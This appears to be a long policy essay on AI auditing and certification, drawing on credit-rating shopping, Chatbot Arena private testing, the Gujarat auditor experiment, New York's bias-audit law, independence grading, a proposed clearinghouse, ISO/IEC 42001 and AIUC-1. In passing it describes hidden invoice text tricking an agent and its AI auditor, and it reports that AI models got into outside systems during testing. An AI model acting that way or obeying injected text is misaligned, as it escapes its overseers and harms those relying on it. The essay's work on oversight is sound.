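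Testimony to the official inquiry into the crisis fits the statistics. Eric Kolchinsky, who had run the Moody's team that rated CDOs, said he managed to refuse just one particularly questionable deal. The banker went to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

The case for catering has some gaps. Only about 11 per cent of the deals had a rating from just one of the two agencies, and those deals may have been unusual in ways the data do not record. S&P also moved towards Moody's when its own model was more generous, which is odd for a firm under pressure to be lenient. Griffin and colleagues suggest that banks often designed deals to fit Moody's model, but accept that they can't entirely rule out other explanations.

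The two studies agree that shopping among honest agencies doesn't explain their results, but they disagree about where it matters. Becker and Milbourn expected it to be a bigger problem in complex securities such as CDOs, because a bank could prevent an unwelcome rating by withholding information. Griffin and colleagues studied CDOs and found that catering fitted better. The studies also differ on how competition does damage. Becker and Milbourn argue that it lowers the value of an honest reputation throughout an industry, in which case a regulator might accept fewer and more profitable agencies. In Griffin and colleagues' account, an agency responds to a lenient competitor on a particular deal, and the remedy is to stop the bank from playing one agency off against the other. This second account seems closer to the position of an AI auditor bidding for a developer's contract, though its evidence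 comes from a single, unusually bad market.

### Private attempts on an AI leaderboard

The clearest AI counterpart to rating shopping involves Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that has become a standard way to compare AI models. A user types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into scores, and a 100-point lead means that users would prefer the higher-scoring model about 64 per cent of the time, ignoring ties.

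Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers privately tested many versions of a model before one score appeared publicly. Between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private versions from Meta, just before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories. In terms of the Sift example, Meta had up to 27 ratings to choose from, while the universities had only one.

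To measure the advantage, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. A developer free to publish only the better score would have gained several places each time, in the first case by luck.

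LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several of the paper's claims. It says that the scores of the identical copies differed by no more than the expected statistical error. That is true, since each score was uncertain by about 20 points either way, but anyone shopping for a good score benefits from that error. If 27 identical copies all had scores that uncertain, the best would be about 20 points too high on average.

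The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' April 2025 paper gives inconsistent figures for its simulation, reporting a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena replied that the simulation's result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new users voted on the published model. An 11-point lead means winning about 51.6 per cent of the time, which is a tiny advantage but can still be worth a place or two when models are close together.

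LMArena has a good point about new votes. A bond that gets a AAA by luck keeps it until the agency reviews it, but a model on the leaderboard keeps receiving votes from new users, so the effect of luck on its score fades. Not all of the gain is luck. If a developer tests five versions that really differ and releases the one people like best, users get a better model, at least by the standards of Arena's voters. The organisers called this positive in a statement reported by The Decoder.

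However, new votes do not remove the advantage of practice, because every private version also collects users' questions, which a developer can use for training. By varying the amount of Arena data used to train a model, Singh and colleagues raised its win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent on a test built from similar questions. LMArena objected that this was a fixed test of 500 questions with an AI judge, not the live leaderboard. The experiment therefore shows that such data can help a developer prepare for this kind of test, but not how many places the developer would gain on the leaderboard.

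They also disagree about whether the rules were fair. Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. LMArena says it published its policy in March 2024, lets any developer submit as many versions as it has capacity for, and had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard, employs many of the paper's authors. The paper discloses this and says Cohere had submitted no private versions before the experiments. Its authors had a commercial reason to complain, but also had access to the leaderboard that most academics lacked.

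Arena has changed some of its rules. According to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated on 30 April, a model tested anonymously before release now has a "preliminary" score until enough people have voted on the released version. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, which Singh and colleagues had asked for. Once it starts testing a model that is already public, it will not stop, and it publishes the score.

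Developers can still test several unreleased versions, receive the results privately, and withdraw a version at any time. The paper had recommended publishing every private score permanently and setting a public limit on how many versions a developer can test at once, such as three. Arena adopted neither recommendation in those rules. The rules deal with most of the luck in a published score, but readers still can't tell whether a developer made two attempts or 27.

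AI audits have no such correction, because nobody votes again on an auditor's opinion. A company looking for the auditor it promised under the White House accord could ask three firms how they would judge its controls, then hire the most lenient. This would be shopping even though only one firm wrote a report, and the public would know only that firm's name. The other two might conclude that they should be more lenient to win the next contract.

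### Possible remedies

One remedy is to disclose every rating a company has sought. Griffin and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which shopping becomes harmless if investors know how many ratings the issuer requested. A supermarket that knew Sift's maker had bought five ratings could subtract the expected 11.6 points from the published score. If it saw all five scores, it could do better by averaging them. The average would have a standard deviation of only about 4.5, so shopping would give buyers more information than a single rating.

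Disclosure is harder to enforce when the shopping happens in conversation. A banker could learn an agency's likely view before asking for a formal rating, and an AI developer could do the same with auditors. A disclosure rule would have to cover these early approaches, perhaps by making the company register each one before the assessor looks at anything. The rule also wouldn't stop catering, which produces no bad rating to disclose. Griffin and colleagues therefore want agencies to publish their assumptions, methods, fees and every departure from their models. An AI auditor could likewise publish its planned tests and explain any it dropped, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

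A stronger remedy is to let a third party assign the auditor. The developer then can't shop for one, and the auditor gains no business by pleasing it. The SEC studied assigned credit ratings in 2012, though some observers doubted that much reform would follow, and a field experiment in India has tried randomly assigning pollution auditors. The danger is that assignment guarantees work to every firm on the list, much as designation guaranteed demand for the rating agencies. Whoever assigns the auditors would need to check their verdicts and stop sending work to careless ones. In a young field with few qualified auditors, it would also need to know which of them can test which systems.

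Users could pay for certification instead, as investors once paid for credit ratings. Griffin and colleagues cite research finding that issuer-paid ratings were less accurate and less timely, and that competition from Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, improved S&P's ratings. Competition may therefore do more good when raters compete for business from the people who rely on their ratings. But users can also have reasons to want a good rating. An investor who already owns a bond may not welcome a downgrade, and a supermarket that has spent a year installing Sift may not want to hear that the system is biased.

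Copying is also a worse problem than it used to be, since a customer can now forward a report to a thousand others in seconds. A group of supermarkets could avoid this problem by agreeing to share the cost of an assessment before it begins. They would probably ask for the tests that mattered most to them, such as a test of whether Sift would expose them to a lawsuit. Job applicants would need some other way to pay for the tests that mattered to them.

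## Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Factories, like borrowers under the issuer-pays model, often choose and pay the people who assess them. For two years, four economists and the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat stopped half of a group of factories from choosing their own auditors. The economists also arranged independent pollution measurements to find out which auditors had told the truth.

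### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an audit system that the High Court of Gujarat introduced in 1996. Factories likely to cause heavy pollution had to hire a private firm to visit in each of three seasons, measure air and water pollution and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. On paper the rules were strict. Every audit team needed four members with relevant degrees and had to renew its certification every two years. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose its certification for a false report.

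The regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, but factories paid about 24,000 (then about $480) for an audit. At that price, many auditors probably invented some of their readings.

The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a reformed system, while the other 240 kept the ordinary one. The reform had four parts:

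1. Random assignment: the researchers drew each plant's auditor at random from certified firms that had volunteered, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A fixed fee from a common pool: every auditor received 45,000 rupees per plant, whatever it reported. The money came from research funds.
3. Re-checks: staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits and repeated one in five of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
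4. Pay for accuracy: in the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per plant, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

If an auditor invented ten readings, and each independently had a one-in-five chance of being re-checked, the probability of at least one re-check would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some of the ordinary plants without warning the auditors. Ordinary auditors had reported 7 per cent of plants over the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust from a plant's boiler chimney, but the re-checks found 59 per cent over it. The auditors had put 73 per cent of plants at between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, while the re-checks found only 19 per cent in that range. A reading slightly under the limit keeps a client out of trouble and probably attracts less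 suspicion than a very low one. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of ordinary audit readings falsely showed that a plant had complied.

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement didn't come merely from attracting more honest firms. But some false reporting continued. At the reformed plants, auditors put 39 per cent of particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the re-checks.

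About six months after the last audits, the reformed plants were also polluting less than the ordinary plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the ordinary group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11.

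The share of readings within the legal limits did not rise significantly, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many were still over the limit afterwards. Those plants probably cut the most because of how the regulator set penalties. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports led plants to clean up where a severe penalty was likely. An honest audit of an AI developer might similarly change little if a developer that fails faces no consequences.

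### What the experiment leaves open

Every reformed plant got all the changes, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and keep inventing readings. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business. If the fee did not cover the cost of the work, an honest auditor would lose money.

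The evidence about two parts of the reform is weaker. The pollution that auditors reported at reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, though something else could have changed at the same time. Audit firms that had recently been re-checked also became more accurate at their ordinary plants, perhaps because they expected re-checks there too. A government that copied only the random assignment would be using a measure that the researchers never tested alone.

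Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. Three differences matter most for AI:

- Auditors and re-checkers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants with the same equipment and procedures, and compared the results with a legal limit. AI auditors often have no agreed test and no agreed limit. If two of them disagreed about whether a chatbot would help a terrorist, a re-check might not show which was wrong.
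- A chimney is still there two weeks later, but an AI developer may have changed its model by then. A re-checker would need access to the version that the auditor tested.
- Visits in Gujarat took about a day. An auditor might need months to learn how a frontier developer trains and monitors its models, and a new auditor every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

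They also expect auditors to guard their reputations more carefully in markets with only a few large audit firms, but add that recent American history shows concern for reputation is not enough without regulation. Two years may also have been too short to reveal every weakness, since re-checkers could eventually collude with auditors.

In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its auditor directly. They tried to change that by promoting their findings to Indian government agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. New York City's rules for auditing AI let companies choose their own auditors.

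### New York City's bias audits

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

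The audit centres on the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a New York supermarket using Sift, the program that ranks job applicants, shortlists 400 of 1,000 men and 240 of 800 women. The selection rates are 40 and 30 per cent, so the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, which is commonly used in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the supermarket could publish the 0.75 and keep using Sift unless another law prohibited it.

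Auditors must calculate the ratio for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them. In the city's example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", women as a group have a ratio of 0.82, but the 12 Asian women among them have a ratio of 0.33. The law does not require auditors to test for age.

The city's rules define an independent auditor as someone "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment" on everything the audit covers. An auditor fails the test in any of three situations:

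- It has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool.
- It has an employment relationship with the employer or the tool's vendor at any point during the audit.
- It has a direct financial interest, or a significant indirect one, in either company during the audit.

The definition covers shares and jobs but not the audit fee or who chooses the auditor. The supermarket can pick the auditor or let Sift's maker do it. Several employers can rely on one audit if they contribute their own data. The bans on jobs and investments apply only during the audit, so an auditor could accept a job with Sift's maker the week after signing a favourable report. A cooling-off period would prevent this.

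### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In late 2023, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants about an automated tool. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit.

These figures don't mean that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such a tool, and others may have decided that the law does not cover theirs. The city's rules apply only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or can overrule other conclusions, including a human's. If the supermarket gave Sift's score and a manager's opinion equal weight, and neither could overrule the other, it would not need an audit. Another shop with the same software might need one if it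 gave the score more weight. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and outsiders had no way to check.

Employers also have a reason to hide a bad audit. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. Hiring software may be that fair, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below the threshold. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then did not publish the audit. One employer published an audit with ratios below 0.8 and later took it down, though *Null Compliance* notes that the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York.

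As with rating shopping, the published results can then look too good, but here an employer needs only one audit and can leave a bad result unpublished. Fines of $1,500 a day would total $547,500 over a year, and a discrimination lawsuit based on the employer's own published figures could cost far more. A lawyer might reasonably advise the employer not to publish and to risk the fine.

In published reports, auditors may also omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, because ratios based on a handful of people are unreliable. Employers omitted 20 per cent of the ratios for this reason, mostly for indigenous groups. Those groups are small in most companies' data, so how the software treats them may remain unknown unless employers pool their records.

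### Who checked the auditors

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who examines how public agencies perform, published a review of the law's first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective". City staff had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. Of the test calls they made to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75 per cent never reached the department.

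Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that some of the 17 potential violations concerned the auditor's independence. They also report that the helpline told a test caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It declined to investigate all the potential violations, look for offenders without waiting for complaints, or find out why it received so few complaints. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

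The law firm DLA Piper advises employers, and Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells these audits, so both firms gain business if employers fear stricter enforcement. Even so, their accounts of the review agree. Violations may be more common among employers in general than among the 32 companies, because all 32 had at least published an audit.

The Comptroller's staff checked whether the audits met the law's requirements rather than repeating the calculations. In Gujarat, a similar review of paperwork would have missed most of the false reports, because the invented readings were designed to look normal. Bias audits should be easier to re-check than most AI audits, because the rules specify the calculation. The city could obtain the original data for one audit in five and ask a second auditor to recalculate the ratios. The second auditor would need the employer's records of individual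 applicants, because if the employer had deleted some rejected women from a spreadsheet, recalculating from that spreadsheet would give the same flattering ratio.

### A literature of proposals

New York's auditors have a set calculation to perform, but much of the research on AI auditing is still at the stage of proposing how to audit. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed research on audits that examine how an AI model works with the software, people and setting around it. They screened 4,259 documents and found 58 that qualified. Of these, 65.5 per cent proposed or described an approach to auditing instead of applying an existing one.

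Such audits matter because a fault can lie outside the model. Suppose Sift's ranking model treats older applicants fairly, but the supermarket's online form cuts off each work history after 2,000 characters. People with long careers would lose part of their experience before Sift receives it, and an auditor who tested only the model would find nothing wrong. New York's rules are better than many tests in this respect because they generally require data from the tool's actual use. But an audit under those rules would still not catch this fault, because they do not cover age.

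Davis and colleagues compared proposed AI audits with aerospace audits, in which external auditors follow an established standard and test the whole system for system-wide faults. They found large gaps between the two, and found that access to information strongly influenced how researchers designed their AI audits. For instance, an auditor without access to the model may test only what an ordinary user can see.

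The review's searches took place in November 2024, so it misses two years of a fast-growing field, including the frontier audit proposals of 2026. It also leaves out audits that examine only a model, and its findings may not apply to them. For the audits it does cover, the evidence suggests that an accreditor would find few established methods to require.

### Grading independence

New York's rules treat an auditor as either independent or not. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) instead proposes three separate grades from 0 to 3. The grades are for audits of AI agents, which act with little supervision. A supermarket might use such an agent, for example, to check and pay suppliers' invoices. Ghanem and Al-Bander think a program that merely scores applications for a human needs only a conventional audit.

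Principal independence concerns who controls the auditor. The grade is 0 if the team that runs the agent also audits it, 1 if another team under the same management does, and 2 if the supermarket pays an outside firm to do it. For a 3, someone other than the supermarket must appoint and pay the auditor, and the auditor must have enforceable rights of access. The ordinary auditors in Gujarat would have got a 2, which is the grade of most outside AI audits today.

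Substrate independence concerns the technology that the auditor and the agent share. Auditors increasingly use AI, and an auditor's AI may have the same blind spots as the agent if both run on the same model. Hidden text in a fraudulent invoice might trick the agent into paying and also cause the auditor's AI to classify the payment as proper. The supermarket could have this problem even if it hired a completely independent firm. A person who checks the invoice by hand shares none of the agent's software, so that check scores a 3 for substrate independence.

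An auditor's AI is less useful when it shares blind spots with the agent it audits. If each misses 20 per cent of faults and their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of faults. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12 per cent. With a perfect correlation, both miss 20 per cent, and the auditor adds nothing. Adding more auditors of the same kind helps little. If the misses of each pair of auditors have a correlation of 0.5, nine AI auditors are equivalent to only 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent ones. Using models from different companies may not be enough, since Ghanem and Al-Bander cite research in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent judges.

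Evidence independence depends on who could have altered the records. If an agent pays an invoice twice and then reports that it paid once, an auditor who relies on that report has grade 0 evidence. A log kept by the agent's provider is grade 1, because the agent can't change it but the provider can. Evidence is grade 2 if an outside witness keeps a digital fingerprint of each record, so that any later change would show. It is grade 3 if secure hardware creates the record, which prevents the provider from inventing it.

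The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a regulator appoints and pays the auditor (3), but the auditor uses the same AI model as the agent (0) and relies on the provider's logs (1), the overall grade is 0. Independence from the supermarket's management does not help the auditor notice a trick that fools both AIs. The three separate grades are more useful than the overall grade because they show the supermarket what to fix.

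In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, an ordinary internal audit that uses a second AI agent and the provider's logs exposes only 5.9 per cent of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure depends on the values they chose for how often the two AIs share a blind spot and how often the internal team reports what it finds. It illustrates how these weaknesses multiply but is not an estimate for real audits.

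The grades don't measure skill either. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that a high grade for a badly designed audit would mean only "well-attested irrelevance". They also point out that a genuine record may be incomplete. For example, even a perfectly secure log of 1,000 invoices is no evidence about another 4,000 that it leaves out. They would therefore require auditors to state what each record covers.

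### A clearinghouse for AI auditors

On 28 September 2026, the day before the White House accord, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, published a plan to take the choice of auditor away from AI developers. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) recommends creating a federal clearinghouse and government oversight of audit firms, accrediting auditors against minimum standards, funding the market through industry fees, and having the clearinghouse assign auditors to audits. Anthropic's idea of pooled funding is similar to the industry fees, but the plan would also determine who does each audit.

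| | Gujarat experiment | Proposed clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Plants that the researchers drew at random | Companies that opt in to the fee |
| Who chooses the auditor | The researchers, by random draw | The clearinghouse |
| Who provides the money | Research funders, at a fixed rate per audit | The AI industry |
| Who may audit | Firms the regulator had already certified | Firms that pass a new accreditation process |
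| Who checks the auditors | Engineering colleges, which repeat one reading in five | The government, which oversees audit firms |
| Pay for accuracy | Yes, in the second year | Not among the four recommendations |

The most important difference is that developers could decline to pay the fee. In Gujarat, a plant that disliked its new auditor could not return to its old one. Under the Federation's plan, careful developers might join while a reckless one stayed out and hired a friendly auditor. Joining would have to bring some advantage, such as cheaper insurance or access to government contracts, or the developers that most needed an honest audit would have the least reason to accept one.

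The clearinghouse's assignments would be harder to manipulate if it drew auditors at random from qualified firms, as in Gujarat, than if an official chose them. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of party politics, and so it wants agencies to oversee private auditors instead of doing all the technical work themselves. Politicians could also pressure a federal clearinghouse, for example to send a lenient auditor to a company they liked.

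Accreditation and government oversight are weaker than Gujarat's re-checks. Gujarat's ordinary auditors were already certified, and the regulator could withdraw their certificates, but the false reports continued. Even a well-funded clearinghouse would need a way to discover when an auditor's verdict was wrong. A second team could repeat a sample of the tests on the same version of the model, or someone could plant a known fault and see whether the auditor reports it. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical argument for planting faults, and the method may suit AI better than factories, because a developer can add a hidden flaw to a copy of a model without endangering anyone.

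The strongest objection to assigned auditors is that they may not know enough. Any certified firm in Gujarat could measure the same list of pollutants, but an expert in hiring bias may know nothing about pathogens. The clearinghouse could accredit firms for particular tasks and draw only from those qualified for each audit. If only two firms can test whether an AI system would help with biological weapons, the draw offers little variety, and both may have worked for the developer before. It would still stop the developer from rewarding the more lenient firm with the next contract. Letting developers choose doesn't guarantee expertise either, since they can use their knowledge of the field to find a weak auditor as easily as a strong one.

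Access is harder to solve, because an assigned auditor can be shut out just as a hired one can. *Null Compliance* reports that most employers in New York lease their software, so neither they nor their auditors usually have direct access to the vendor's model and training data. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules leave auditors or standards bodies to decide how auditors get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A developer might be even more reluctant to open its systems to an assigned auditor than to one it chose, especially if the assigned auditor also audits its rivals.

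The law helped auditors in Gujarat, because a factory that failed to submit a required audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. A voluntary clearinghouse could instead make access a condition of membership. Developers would agree in advance to let any assigned auditor test unreleased models and read specified records under a standard confidentiality agreement. If a developer later refused, the auditor could list in its public report what it had requested but not received.

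## ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1: certificates based on private standards

The proposed clearinghouse would use only accredited auditors, and accreditation already exists for one kind of AI certificate. In December 2023, two non-governmental bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), published ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard for AI. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM hold certificates, according to the think tank CEPA, which calls the standard AI's first global trust mark. AIUC-1, a newer certificate from a company that also deals in insurance, involves testing AI agents directly. Both certificates have authority mainly because customers ask for them.

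### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means an organisation manages its AI by a defined process. The organisation has to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation decides which apply and explains why it has left out the rest. If the maker of Sift, the program that ranks job applicants, applied for a certificate, the auditor would read its risk assessments, interview the person in charge and check what happened after the last complaint.

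The auditor would not have to find out whether Sift ranks people fairly. Suppose the maker's staff discover that Sift shortlists 40 per cent of men but only 30 per cent of equally qualified women. They record the problem, and a manager accepts the risk for now, with a review in six months. The standard sets no maximum gap, so the company may have followed its process perfectly. A good auditor might ask whether the manager had considered discrimination law, but could still recommend the certificate.

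The company also chooses how much of its business the certificate covers. CEPA notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft obtained certificates for parts of their AI operations. Sift's maker could get a certificate for only the chatbot that answers customers' billing questions and truthfully put "ISO 42001 certified" at the top of its website, though the supermarket would learn nothing about Sift from that.

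Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates, and both disclosed in 2026 that their models had got into outside systems during testing. Those incidents don't prove the certificates were wrong, because a well-managed company can still have a model that misbehaves. A certifier would want to know whether the companies detected the incidents, found the causes and changed their procedures. But customers who took the certificate as a sign of a safe model were relying on something no auditor had checked.

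A defined process can still be useful, because a company with nobody in charge of AI risk may never compare its shortlisting rates. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, an AI video company, told CEPA that standards had given it structure for managing AI risks, while rigid laws struggled to keep pace with the technology. Better evidence would come from comparing how often AI systems fail at certified companies and at similar uncertified ones.

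### Who writes the standard

The members of the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI are national standards bodies, and each participating country has one vote. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. No single company can therefore change the text on its own, whereas Anthropic could drop its promise to pause without anyone else's approval.

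The experts who write the drafts are unpaid, so their employers have to cover their time and travel, often for several years. Large technology companies, consultancies and certifiers can afford this and expect some return from it. A charity for older job seekers would have trouble sending anyone, and the rejected applicants have no seat. Many poorer countries take little or no part. Some outside organisations can join as liaisons, which lets them comment but not vote. ISO also sells the finished standard, so an applicant must pay to find out what Sift's maker had to do.

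Certifiers have an interest in the standard too. BSI, the national standards body, casts the United Kingdom's vote, and its group also sells ISO/IEC 42001 certificates through a separate company, BSI Assurance UK Ltd. This separates the two jobs to some extent, but the group still earns more if the standard becomes popular, which it would not if few companies could meet it.

### From Geneva to the certificate

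ISO and IEC do not inspect companies or issue certificates. The path from the standard to Sift's maker has three more stages:

1. ISO and IEC set rules for certifiers. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to every body that certifies management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which came out in 2025, adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems, including what their auditors must know about AI.
2. A national accreditor examines the certifier against these rules. In the UK this is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), the national accreditation body.
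3. The certifier audits Sift's maker and decides whether to issue a certificate. It then returns each year for a shorter audit and repeats the full one after three years.

BSI was the first certifier to pass the second stage in the UK, according to UKAS, which assessed it during and after a pilot. BSI (2025) announced its UKAS accreditation on 17 November, along with one from the Dutch accreditor, RvA. BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) reported the UKAS accreditation on 27 January as the world's first of its kind.

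Besides reading the certifiers' paperwork, UKAS staff watched them at work in the UK, the United States, China and India during the pilot, according to a UKAS progress report. An observer can notice when an auditor asks poor questions or doesn't understand the answers. But the auditor knows someone is watching, so this test is easier to pass than Gujarat's unannounced re-checks.

Certifiers pay UKAS for accreditation, so the issuer-pays model applies here too. UKAS has no British competitor, which makes it harder for certifiers to shop for a more lenient accreditor, but they can apply in other countries. By March 2026, BSI had a third accreditation, from the American body ANAB (BSI, 2026).

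### Certificates without accreditation

Anyone can buy ISO/IEC 42001, audit a company against it and issue a certificate. ISO does not license certifiers, and in most places accreditation is voluntary. Many unaccredited certificates come from firms that could not pass an accreditor's examination or never tried. BSI, which competes with unaccredited providers, warned of a "wild west" of unchecked or unaccredited providers in its announcement, reprinted as *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001*.

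Some unaccredited certificates come from serious firms. Customers wanted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates almost two years before UKAS accredited anyone to issue them, and a certifier has to carry out audits before an accreditor can watch one. A certificate from 2024 may therefore lack the UKAS mark only because of when it was issued.

The supermarket could check a certificate from Sift's maker in four steps:

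1. Look for the accreditor's mark and name on the certificate itself. The certifier's own logo does not show that it has accreditation.
2. Find the certifier in the accreditor's records. UKAS has an online service called CertCheck for finding accredited certifiers.
3. Confirm that the accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for BSI runs to 34 pages and lists its offices around the world with the activities each one may carry out. The April version was number 191, so an old copy may be wrong.
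4. Read the scope of the certificate, which should name the products and sites it covers.

These steps take perhaps half an hour and would expose a worthless certificate much more reliably than looking at the badge, but they would not reveal a poor audit by an accredited certifier.

### How AIUC-1 works

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which former Anthropic staff helped found, deals in certification, auditing and insurance for AI agents. It developed the AIUC-1 standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organisation MITRE, according to the assessment firm Schellman. More than 60 security leaders from large American companies belong to an AIUC-1 consortium. Their companies buy AI agents, so the standard probably reflects buyers' concerns. Members of the public who deal with agents bought by others have no comparable group.

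AIUC-1 covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it includes requirements for how a company runs its processes, but it also calls for technical tests of the agent. If the supermarket used an agent to answer customers' questions and issue refunds, testers would try to trick it into revealing another customer's address or refunding an order nobody had placed. They would also check whether it invented a returns policy.

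The agent then needs retesting every quarter. This matters because its maker may change the underlying model or connect it to new software. If a harmful change is equally likely at any time of year, it would go untested for an average of six months under annual testing and six weeks under quarterly testing.

Repeated tests also catch rarer faults. Suppose one attack in 500 succeeds against the refund agent, and testers try 200 each quarter. The chance that a single round exposes the fault is 1 − 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 33 per cent. Over four rounds, it is 1 − 0.998⁸⁰⁰, or about 80 per cent. The gain depends on using new attacks each time, since an agent that resisted an attack in March will probably resist the same one in June.

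Fieldguide sells AI agents to accounting and advisory firms, and in May it announced that they had earned AIUC-1 certification (Fieldguide, 2026). AIUC issued the certificate, but Schellman, the first auditor AIUC had authorised, carried out the assessment. *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported Fieldguide's statement that it was the first platform in its category to meet "the world's reference standard" for AI agents, a rank that no outside body has given AIUC-1.

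AIUC also accredits the auditors. Sensiba (2026), a Californian accounting firm, announced in November that it had become a fully accredited AIUC-1 assessor. The word "accredited" can mislead a buyer who knows it from UKAS. AIUC, which accredited Sensiba, owns the AIUC-1 standard and issues the certificates, whereas the body that accredited BSI did not write ISO/IEC 42001 and does not certify companies against it.

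AIUC-1 has gained acceptance quickly. In June the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes computer security, began letting companies on its public registry display the AIUC-1 mark. The Alliance helped develop the standard, so its support is weaker evidence of acceptance than approval from an independent body would be.

### The joint offering with the accountants

On 19 October 2026 AIUC gained a more influential partner, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organisations describe their joint offering as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. Desai explains that the offering combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an accountant's report on a company's security, and includes the quarterly retesting. She calls it a promising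 step, though her firm sells both kinds of assessment.

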